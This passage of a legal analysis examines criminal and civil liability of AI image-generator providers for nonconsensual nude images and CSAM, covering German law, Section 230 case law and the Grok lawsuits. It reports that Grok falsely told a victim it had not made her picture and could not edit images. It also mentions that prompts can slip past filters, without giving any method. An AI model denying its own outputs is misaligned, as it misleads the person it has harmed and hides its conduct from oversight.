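| No moderation, or outdated moderation | May show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Nudity is among the model's stated purposes | Helps to prove intent if other facts suggest misuse |
| CSAM is among the stated purposes | Makes the intent clear |
| Another company modified the model | Liability moves mainly to whoever modified it last |
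| The servers are abroad | Gives no guarantee against prosecution |

For Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, a provider's criminal liability thus depends on the quality of its moderation as well as on what it knows. Any large provider knows that some prohibited requests get through. That knowledge is unlikely to make it an accomplice if its checks are as good as the industry can make them, but could help to convict its managers if it has no checks. The "state of the art" standard changes over time, however, and the study doesn't quantify the risk that criminal law tolerates.

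A court applies the standard as of a date that depends on how the provider released the model. For a hosted service, that is the date of each user request. A provider that learns on Monday that a one-line prompt defeats its filter is therefore in a worse position on Tuesday if it has changed nothing. For an open-weight model that its developer can no longer reach, it is the date of the user's download, which may be years after publication. Safeguards that were adequate when researchers placed a model in a permanent archive could therefore be out of date when somebody downloads it.

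Technical expertise also counts against the provider, since experts can't easily claim to have believed that nobody would misuse an image generator. A company can't safely avoid learning about the risks either, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and of the largest general-purpose models, to assess and monitor them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that this work should reveal whether a model can generate CSAM. A prosecutor could then use the risk assessment to show what the company foresaw. A decision to reject a safeguard because of its price could also become evidence against the company's managers.

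In the University of Passau's account of the study, the lead author said more simply that an operator's conduct may be relevant under criminal law if it "knowingly allows users to create CSAM" without taking suitable countermeasures. This conclusion is tentative because the analysis is an interpretation by four lawyers, and German judges could read the statutes differently. The researchers knew of no criminal proceedings pending against a provider. Presumably they meant in Germany, since the Alien Chat appeal was then under way.

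In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet provider to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that German providers lacked legal certainty until a new law in 2007. CompuServe gave access to files that other people had made and stored, whereas an AI image service generates the file itself, so its managers would find it harder to argue that they only carried other people's content.

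This route to conviction doesn't cover everything that the Chinese courts punished. Sexual chat between an adult and a machine isn't CSAM, so the user commits no offence that the provider could aid. German youth protection law might still apply if children could reach the service, because it penalises making harmful media, including ordinary pornography, available to minors. Whether publishing a model counts as making such media available is an open question.

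### Offences aimed at the tool

Britain has tried to avoid the argument over users and helpers by criminalising some tools themselves, including models optimised for making CSAM. A prosecutor would not need to find a user, a prompt or a finished picture, which would make it much easier to prosecute people who publish small add-ons that teach an ordinary image model to depict abuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues mention such add-ons on the darknet as the clearest case of criminal intent, but a German prosecutor who charged the publisher with aiding would still have to connect the publisher to a crime that somebody committed with the add-on.

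It is unclear whether this offence or the ban on nudification tools, both in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, had taken effect by December. Nobody can be guilty of supplying a tool before the relevant section takes effect, but the ordinary offences of making and possessing CSAM already apply.

German law may also cover some services directly, through a recent offence of operating criminal trading platforms online. The offence could apply to a site that exists to generate CSAM and lets users obtain and share the results, but the courts have not yet settled its limits. In China, courts have convicted people for selling AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, according to an automatically written summary in the OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026). The summary doesn't name the offences, so it is unclear whether the courts punished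 the sellers for the sale itself or for helping their customers.

Offences of this kind work best when the tool has one obvious use, as a nudifier site does. A general image editor that also makes fake nude images of strangers on request is much harder to describe as optimised for abuse. A careless provider of a general service could therefore cause more harm than a small nudifier site and still fall outside these offences.

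## Does the US immunity for user content cover what a model generates?

A provider that was only careless is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. In the United States, it may seek early dismissal under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provided. If Section 230 covers generated pictures, the colleague in the portrait could lose her case before any court examines the company's filters.

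### What the statute protects

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a company that runs an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This protection has three conditions. The company must run an interactive computer service, which in practice means almost anything that gives several people access to a server. The claim must treat the company as a publisher, for example by blaming it for what a user's post says or for leaving the post up. Finally, someone other than the company must have provided the information.

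A hosted image generator is plainly an online service. An open-weight model that a user runs on their own computer may not be, in which case its developer couldn't rely on Section 230 for the pictures it generates. Who provides a generated picture is less clear. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean one picture can have two content providers. A company that is one of them can't claim immunity for the picture, however much the user is to blame.

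Section 230 is a defence, so the company has to prove that it applies. Plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that leave in dispute whether it applies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026).

The statute also has an exception for federal criminal law, so a federal prosecutor could charge a provider over obscenity or CSAM whether or not the immunity covers generated pictures. Courts have generally confined this exception to prosecutions, so a victim who sues for damages under a federal criminal statute usually can't use it. Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, including state criminal law, so a broad reading of the immunity could defeat state bans on nudification tools. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on constitutional grounds, and a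 federal appeals court has temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The immunity also has an exception for intellectual property, but whether it helps a woman whose likeness somebody has misused could depend on where she sues. A person's right to control commercial use of their likeness comes from state law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, limits the exception to federal rights such as copyright and trademark. The California court therefore refused to apply it for financial advisers whose faces had appeared in scam advertisements. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has held that the exception includes state intellectual property rights.

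One Alabama judge suggested that Section 230 immunity doesn't cover CSAM because CSAM is contraband, not "information". Goldman, in *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, calls that judge's rulings "extremely dubious" and the case an outlier. A new judge has since said that the ruling didn't depend on that argument.

### Roommates.com and the line between helping and hosting

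Websites often help users express themselves with forms, menus and suggestions. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008, is the leading case on when such help makes the website partly responsible for the result.

The site matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to pick their preferences in a housemate from preset answers. It used those answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that this was unlawful discrimination. The court refused immunity for the compulsory questions and the filtered searches because the site itself had built these allegedly illegal features. But the site kept its immunity for the "Additional Comments" box, where subscribers could write what they liked, even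 that they wanted housemates of a certain race.

Under the test from that case, a service loses the shield if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The court gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website stays immune if it corrects the spelling of a message that was already libelous, but it loses immunity if it deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because that edit makes an innocent message libelous.

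A neutral tool, by contrast, works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. A search engine that returns results for "white roommate" hasn't contributed to any discrimination that follows. The Ninth Circuit has since applied this idea to a discussion site where a man arranged the drug purchase that killed him, and to the dating app Grindr, where a boy met men who assaulted him. Both companies' features connected people without regard to what they said, and both companies were immune.

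### One nudification request

The man uploads his colleague's portrait and types "take her clothes off". The portrait is lawful, and the instruction, though degrading, isn't a sexual image of anyone. The picture becomes unlawful only when it shows a realistic naked body under her face, and the model supplies that body. On this view, the provider loses its immunity because it added what made the content unlawful, as the website did by deleting "not".

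The provider could argue that a picture of an invented naked adult is legal, and that this one is illegal because it depicts a particular woman who didn't consent, whom the man alone chose. The California court used similar reasoning against the financial advisers, finding that the "core illegality" was the scammers' choice to use their likenesses. But the advisers had accused the social media company Meta only of spreading advertisements that the scammers uploaded. Here, the man's choice of victim produces no illegal picture until the model adds the body, and a company that is responsible "in part" is still a content provider.

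The answer changes if a user makes the picture with one company's tool and posts it on another company's social network. The network is then hosting a user's file, which Section 230 was written to protect. Section 230 can even cover a host's choice of safeguards. *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims that Apple had negligently used weak tools to detect CSAM. The judge cited the "profound cruelty" that the plaintiffs had endured but said she had no choice. A victim of nudification would therefore do better to allege that the company's model made the picture than that the company failed to block it, although both may be true.

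### Is the model a co-author or a tool?

Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who co-wrote Section 230, says it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. His view is evidence of what the drafters wanted, but courts give little weight to statements a legislator makes decades after a vote. The statute's text provides a stronger argument, because a model composes words or pixels that nobody gave it, which is "creation" in an ordinary sense of the word.

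Producing something new can't be enough to lose immunity, though. In 2019 another federal appeals court held that Google was immune when it turned locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. Google created the pins, but the false information came from the locksmiths. The strongest argument against immunity therefore combines creation with material contribution, so that a company loses immunity when what its model adds is what makes the output unlawful. Nudification fits that description far better than the map pins do.

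A provider is also unlikely to succeed in attributing the picture to the people whose photographs were in the training data. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a case against LiveRamp, which allegedly sold dossiers on individuals. The court treated LiveRamp as a content provider of the dossiers because it was partly responsible for creating them. Nobody in the training data drew the colleague's body, and a model blends its sources far more thoroughly than a dossier does.

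On the other side, the internet law scholar Jess Miers argues that generated output depends on the user's request, because the model produces nothing until someone prompts it and the user decides what the output is about. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think a generative advertising tool should count as neutral, as an audience-targeting tool does, because it works the same way whether the advertiser is honest or not. The statute also gives this side some support, since it protects suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a model arguably does all four.

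But that list doesn't include creating content. The user's influence shows that the user is a content provider, but it doesn't show that the company isn't one too. The neutrality defence is weakest for a nudifier site, because its only purpose is built into the service, much as Roommates.com built its questions into the sign-up form.

The case for immunity is strongest when a model only repeats what it receives. If a user tells a chatbot to print "Brian Lee robbed a bank" and it does, every defamatory word came from the user, and the chatbot has added nothing more than a word processor would. Similarly, if a man uploads a real nude photograph of his former partner and asks a service to sharpen it, the violation was complete before the model processed the file. A face swap is harder to classify because the user supplies both the face and the naked body, but the service makes the combination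 that causes the harm.

In most nudification requests, the model generates the whole body rather than repeating what the user supplied. The model adds much less when a user writes pages of detailed sexual dialogue and asks for light editing. A provider therefore has one of its weakest claims to immunity when its model fulfills plain requests like those Grok received in January.

xAI's own description of Grok's picture tool favours the provider's side of this debate. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the company as calling the outputs "images and videos that users create". The state agreed with that description because it helped to defend the ban against a free speech challenge. It argued that Grok Imagine merely facilitates content from users, and cited the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the discussion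 site. A provider could quote the same argument later when a victim sues for damages.

### Forrest and Bouck

The closest rulings so far concern fraudulent advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools helped determine how the finished advertisements looked. A federal judge in California found a factual dispute about Meta's role and refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds.

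*Bouck v. Meta* went further because it concerned text that a model had written. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into WhatsApp groups, where they promoted shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese company. Some advertisements falsely showed Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, promoting an investment group. The shares reached $7.90 in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents, and the investors say they lost more than $300 million.

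They alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. One chose the format and placement of an advertisement, another combined pictures and text that the advertiser had supplied, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to alter pictures and write new text. According to the complaint, there were at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning, including his use of a Reuters journalist's experiment with Advantage+ Creative. The journalist requested an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that line but also wrote new ones, such as a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg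 accepted that the tool wouldn't have written this without the user's inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that the ruling can be read as a general rule for generative AI. Under that rule, the immunity would cover verbatim repetition of a user's words or of material in an index, but not new material. Seeborg more narrowly tied the loss of immunity to false statements that Meta had allegedly written. He took the complaint's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and made no finding that Meta's tools wrote the advertisements that deceived these investors.

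On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, the financial advisers' case, and gave them leave to amend their complaint. The frauds in the two cases were alike, but the advisers had alleged only that Meta's algorithms gave the advertisements a wider audience, which he held was a neutral service.

Baran and colleagues mistakenly place *Bouck* in the Central District of California. The court's captions show that the case is in the Northern District. The location matters because Grok's alleged victims are also suing there. Other judges in that district may find *Bouck* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

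### Why the investors still lost

Meta then sought dismissal using the theory that had defeated its first motion. It argued that if it had helped to write the false advertisements, the investors were complaining about Meta's own statements in connection with a sale of shares. A 1998 federal law bars large class actions that bring such complaints under state law. Seeborg dismissed the case on 11 June 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could bring a different claim. Goldman doubted that they would, because federal securities claims are hard to plead. In July, the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

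A woman whom a model has depicted nude wouldn't face that obstacle, because her case has nothing to do with shares. But Section 230 is only a defence, so without it she would still have to prove her claim. Roommates.com lost its immunity in 2008 but won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that housing discrimination law didn't cover the choice of a housemate. OpenAI defeated a radio host's defamation suit in Georgia in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

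Knowledge may be the hardest element to prove. In his March ruling, Seeborg allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and helping fraud to proceed. The claim for helping fraud requires that Meta knew of the particular fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta replied that software did much of the reviewing, an answer Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

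The same reasoning would help the colleague, because "take her clothes off" is at least as suspicious as an offer of impossible returns. But the reasoning assumes that a company knows whatever its software processes. Goldman complains that the judge dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. A provider that checks every prompt with a classifier could be penalised in the same way, and a court that adopted the rule would need to count effective checks in the provider's favour.

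Baran and colleagues argue that the word "creation" poses another risk for companies. In their view, someone who contributes to unlawful content is liable only as a helper, which requires knowledge or intent, while a creator can be directly liable for some claims without either. The distinction is useful, but Section 230 doesn't determine which kind of liability applies. A court could find that a model created a picture, refuse immunity, and still require proof of negligence or knowledge because the victim's claim depends on it.

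### Anderson v. TikTok

A 2024 Third Circuit ruling could give courts another reason to deny a provider immunity. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died after trying it. Although other users had made the video, the court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them.

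If choosing someone else's video for a user counts as a company's own speech, composing a picture for a user should count even more clearly. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that other generative features may be at risk if recommendation engines lack protection. But *Anderson* would be a risky basis for a nudification claim, because it binds only federal courts within the Third Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit continues to protect recommendations as neutral tools. The colleague doesn't need *Anderson*, because her complaint is about a picture the model made, not how a company ranked someone else's.

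### No ruling yet on sexual images, and no new statute

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a provider from claims over sexual images that its model generated. When the Grok scandal broke, Swift (2026) reported in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that the scandal was far from certain to make courts choose between "creator" and host. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California, and Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that their case could test the law's limits. The first state suits came only in November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

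Congress hasn't settled the matter either. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill, which didn't become law, was much broader than the reasoning in *Bouck*. A website might have lost protection for users' posts just because it used generative AI to sort them. Other senators have since proposed repealing Section 230 after a two-year delay. The TAKE IT DOWN Act created a duty to remove intimate images, but it doesn't specify who counts as the provider of a generated one. In August 2026, Crowell still described the treatment of new generative products as "an issue of first impression", and Congress doesn't appear to have changed the statute since.

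A court may answer this question in a proposed class action in San José over Grok's images. The early disputes have been over whether the plaintiffs may use pseudonyms and whether X's terms require them to sue in Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the court refused to pause or transfer the case in late September. The judge, P. Casey Pitts, refused Meta's request for immunity in *Forrest*.

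## On what grounds can victims and governments sue a provider?

Even if Section 230 gives the provider no immunity, the colleague in the portrait still needs a legal claim. Most of the available claims predate generative AI. They include claims over dangerous products, careless conduct, misused likenesses and dishonest advertising, and each requires proof of different facts. The suits over Grok test nearly all of them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in those suits on whether xAI is liable, so the complaints' accounts of the company's conduct remain allegations.

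### One bikini picture, eleven claims

On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, Drake and Hannaway, 2026), which her lawyers filed in federal court in California on 23 January, describes what followed. X at first refused to remove the picture. Grok told her that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't edit images at all. X took the picture down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it and she had lost about five hours' pay.

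She is suing xAI on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok has depicted in sexualised or revealing pictures made and spread without their consent. Her lawyers want California law to govern the whole case because xAI ran Grok from California. Class actions suit losses too small for anyone to sue over alone, but the members' claims must have enough in common. xAI could argue that a bikini picture and an explicit one raise different legal questions, or that each woman's distress needs separate proof.

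The company has lost the early procedural disputes, which don't concern the merits of the case. A judge let the women remain anonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the court also refused to pause the case or send it to Texas.

### Defective design and negligence

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. One test in California treats a design as defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps plaintiffs who can't inspect a company's systems.

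The complaint lists safeguards that xAI allegedly lacked or applied badly, including filtered training data, adversarial testing by outsiders before release, and checks on prompts and generated images. xAI could also have stopped Grok from posting its edits publicly, or deleted them when the person depicted objected. The complaint quotes a published system prompt under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions imposed them. The prompt suggests that xAI chose to allow adult content, but it doesn't show that the company wanted Grok to undress real people.

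Other companies' products are evidence that safer designs were feasible. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI*, a law journal article, observed in August 2025 that many image generators filter explicit pictures and that ChatGPT refuses to draw famous copyrighted characters. The article called Grok's filters "clearly not enough". It mainly discussed a series of antisemitic posts, so it publicly warned xAI about weak safeguards in general, but not about nudification in particular.

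Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, but only to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed that distinction. The distinction favours the woman in South Carolina, because a missing filter and automatic public posting are both design features. Her injury is a bigger obstacle, because product liability developed around physical injury and property damage, and a court may be unwilling to extend it to distress and a few hours' lost pay.

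Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. Breach may be the easiest part to prove for plain requests in January, when three rival chatbots refused them. xAI might deny that it owed any duty to people who were not using Grok, but it should owe them one because anyone who puts a photo editor inside a social network can foresee harm to the people in the photographs. Courts also limit when a careless defendant must pay for distress alone, which could defeat many claims.

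The woman's lawyers claim more about causation than they can prove. They say of several safeguards that, with any one of them in place, the pictures "would never have been created", but in OpenAI's tests some violating pictures got past all of its checks. Still, she only needs to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped her picture. That is plausible if the user made a one-line request, and less so if the user spent days rewording it.

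Another plaintiff has unusual evidence about causation. "Jane Doe 4", a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, is one of the plaintiffs suing xAI and other AI companies. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that her stepfather allegedly used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. He allegedly started from a photograph of her at the age of 11 and chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Proving this would show that Grok's weak safeguards attracted him. xAI could reply that he would otherwise have found an open-weight model with no safeguards, but it would need evidence that he had the skill and patience to do so.

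### Likeness and reputation

California's right of publicity lets people sue a company that knowingly uses their likeness without consent in a product, or to advertise or sell one. A successful plaintiff receives the greater of $750 or her actual loss, plus any profits from the use. The minimum matters when the harm is humiliation, which can't be given a dollar value. If 10,000 women qualified, the minimum awards would total $7.5 million.

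The women have good evidence that xAI profited from demand for these pictures. Their lawyers call the period before 8 January, when anyone on X could use the feature, a kind of "free trial". After that, when non-subscribers asked the Grok account to undress someone, it replied with a link to a page selling subscriptions, which started at $8 a month. It is less clear that xAI used any particular woman's likeness to sell Grok. The South Carolina woman's picture dates from the free period, and xAI did not use it in an advertisement. Her best reply is that each public picture advertised Grok's abilities to everyone who saw it.

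Defamation covers only part of the harm, because it requires a false statement of fact that reaches other people and damages the victim's reputation. A realistic picture can imply that the victim posed for it, and this victim's picture had no label saying it was generated. But Grok posted its pictures in reply to the requests for them, so anyone reading the thread could tell that the picture was fake, while someone who received only a saved copy could not.

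The remaining claims in the suit have more serious weaknesses.

| Claim | What she must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Grok departed from its intended design | Her lawyers also allege that xAI designed it to behave this way |
| Public nuisance | Interference with a right that the whole public shares, and special harm to her | Control over one's likeness is an individual right |
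| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct that was meant to cause severe distress or disregarded the danger of it | xAI didn't act against her in particular |
| Intrusion, and privacy under California's constitution | A serious invasion of something private | She had posted the photograph publicly, and the altered body is invented |
| Unfair competition | An unlawful or unfair practice that cost her money or property | Courts can order repayment but not damages, and she may have paid xAI nothing |

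Her lawyers also want a court order to prevent further pictures. They argue that xAI's mid-January restrictions did nothing to stop Grok from producing them in the United States. By April, however, NBC News found that Grok refused or ignored many direct requests. A judge may hesitate to order a change that the company has largely made, although indirect requests still worked and the company could loosen its filters again.

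### Statutes about sexual images

None of the 11 claims relies on a statute about intimate images. Such laws usually require nudity or sexual conduct, so they may not cover an image of someone in a bikini. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't give victims a right to sue.

The three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March can rely on a much stronger statute, because the pictures allegedly show them naked and use photographs taken when they were minors. US federal law counts an altered photograph of an identifiable child as CSAM if it appears to show the child in sexually explicit conduct. Victims of certain CSAM offences can claim their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, compared with a minimum of $750 under California's publicity law.

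To get that sum, they must show that xAI *knowingly* produced, distributed or possessed the pictures. They allege that its servers generated each file, stored it and sent it to the customer. That may prove the acts, but it doesn't prove that anyone at xAI knew about the files. If general knowledge of such misuse is enough, almost every large provider could face these claims. If the law requires knowledge of the particular picture, a provider is safe from them until a reviewer sees it or somebody reports it. The teenagers also accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. That claim is weak because it requires a commercial sex act and a venture in which the company took part.

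The man who made the teenagers' pictures allegedly used another company's app, which sent his requests to Grok. The teenagers allege that xAI sold access to its servers, not a copy of the model. If they are right, xAI could have checked every picture before releasing it, which might make it harder for xAI to blame the app's operator.

Minnesota's statute avoids most of these problems of proof by banning services that let users create such images. The ban took effect on 1 August with fines of $500,000, and xAI's first attempt to block it failed, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The temporary order from the federal appeals court now blocks the ban.

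### When an output becomes training data

In a proposed class action from August 2026, the plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create non-consensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then uses those images to train the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

If this is true, it weakens the company's usual defence, because users who ask for a picture don't ask xAI to copy it into a training set. Storing and reusing the picture would be xAI's own acts, long after the user had left. They would also cause a different harm, because the victim's image could help the model make abuse images of other children, and deleting the original file wouldn't undo that.

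The plaintiff will need xAI's internal records to prove any of this. She must show that her pictures, or others like them, were in the training data. For some claims, she must also show that the company knew. An automatic process that collected all outputs would be evidence of carelessness but not necessarily of knowledge. Tracing a later picture back to hers would be harder still, because a model blends its training examples. A claim based on the copying itself would not require her to do that.

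### Governments and misleading safety claims

A government can sue xAI under consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to mislead the public, without having to show that the company violated any one woman's privacy. Baltimore did so on 24 March, and its lawyers said it was the largest city at the time to have sued xAI over deepfakes (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). In its complaint, the City of Baltimore (2026) asks for a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers, surrender of profits, and an order to stop.

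Virginia and Oregon filed the first state suits on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the defendants removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes him. Stanciuc notes that SpaceX told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

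The two complaints overlap without being identical. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, compares them.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | The companies misdescribed their safeguards and how well they enforced them | The companies gave misleading assurances of safety |
| Silence | They intentionally concealed risks | They failed to disclose known, significant defects |
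| The product itself | No separate claim | Offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unconscionable practice |
| Maximum penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

To prove deception, a state has to compare what the company told the public with what Grok did at the time. On 14 January, for example, Musk posted that, with adult content switched on, Grok was "supposed" to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones. Journalists obtained nudes of real people the next day. Musk's lawyers could answer that "supposed" describes a goal, not a promise. The states will have a stronger case if they rely on specific statements that a protection was already working.

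Deception claims leave a large gap because they rarely apply to a company that makes no promises. The operator of a nudifier site who openly advertises that it undresses anybody may be telling the truth. Claims about concealed defects narrow the gap only slightly, since people already know what such a site does. The law would then reward providers for making no safety commitments, even though public commitments are useful to users and regulators.

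Oregon's extra claim matters because it doesn't depend on a false statement. If the court accepts it, a company can break the law by releasing an image editor with inadequate safeguards, even if it was frank about those safeguards. But rules on unconscionable practices mainly protect customers from sellers who take advantage of them, and many of Grok's victims never bought anything from xAI, so Oregon will have to persuade the court that the rule covers harm to people outside the sale. The court would also have to decide how much protection is adequate.

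The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. Oregon wants it to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. Forty wilful violations would cost at most $1 million there and $100,000 in Virginia, both trivial sums for SpaceX. Counting each picture could produce an enormous sum, but generating a picture doesn't create a new misleading statement. The orders to change the product may therefore matter more, and their wording will determine how much choice the company's engineers keep.

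### Can terms of use shift the loss?

xAI's suit against Terry Harwood tries to pass some of these costs to a user. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reported that the company accuses him of violating its terms of service. Police had arrested him in February, and he faces separate criminal charges in South Carolina. xAI wants damages, in an amount it hasn't specified, and a permanent ban on his using its platform, according to The Next Web.

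xAI's terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", so the breach would be easy to prove if Harwood did what the company alleges. Techdirt explains that xAI also relies on an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover losses he causes the provider. If Harwood's victims sued xAI and won, he would have to reimburse the company. In asking for this, xAI assumes that a court might order it to pay victims, but it doesn't admit that it owes them anything.

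An indemnity clause lets a provider recover only what the user can pay, so it will shift very little of the loss to most users. Criminal prosecution is probably a better deterrent, and xAI says its reports led to at least 244 arrests in 2026.

Texas law, which may govern the Harwood case, creates a further problem for xAI. Texas courts enforce a promise to cover another party's own negligence only if the contract states it expressly and conspicuously. A victim who wins a negligence claim against xAI will have proved xAI's own negligence, so xAI's clause would have to meet this standard to cover the claim. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

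The user must also have agreed to the terms. In a privacy suit by another Grok user, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The judge therefore refused to enforce a clause requiring users to sue in Texas. The same reasoning could defeat an indemnity, because a user who never accepted the terms didn't promise to pay. Harwood's case may depend on different screens, and on what he saw when he allegedly opened several accounts.

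A woman who has never used X or Grok isn't bound by their terms. But many people targeted with Grok had X accounts, and users took the photographs from their posts. xAI has tried to use its terms against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued in New York over sexual deepfakes of her. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that the company sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken a clause in the terms by suing elsewhere. Even if xAI wins, the clause determines only where she can sue and doesn't make her responsible for what a stranger asked Grok to do. The extra legal expense could still persuade a victim with less money to give up.

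### Courts that have ruled on fault

Courts in China and Germany have decided civil cases about what a model produced. None of the cases below concerned sexual images, but the judges had to answer similar questions about users, operators and precautions.

Two Chinese cases involved Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that sold access to another company's image model. Users who asked for Ultraman got recognisable copies. The court held that the operator had itself infringed copyright, and faulted it for having no complaints channel, no warning to users about infringement and no labels on generated pictures. It ordered the operator to block enough prompts that ordinary requests no longer produced the character, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The operator didn't have to remove Ultraman from any training data, because it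 hadn't trained the model.

The Hangzhou case concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small add-on models on them and shared the results. The court held that the platform had helped its users infringe, and awarded 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The judges considered how the platform earned money, how famous the character was, how visible the add-ons were and how easily the platform could have acted.

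The Guangzhou reasoning applies well to nudification. An operator can't excuse itself by saying that someone else built the model, and blocking ordinary requests to undress people is a modest demand. But a warning and a label would do little for the colleague, since a labelled fake nude still humiliates her. The subject's fame is also a poor test, because it would protect an actress more readily than an office worker, even though a request to undress either is equally easy to recognise.

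A Shanghai court held the operator of a face-swap applet, a small program inside the WeChat app, liable for infringing a photographer's rights. The operator had offered the photographer's videos as templates into which users could insert their own faces. Because it chose and supplied the templates, it had provided far more than a tool. A service with ready-made "undress" buttons or sexual poses would be in much the same position.

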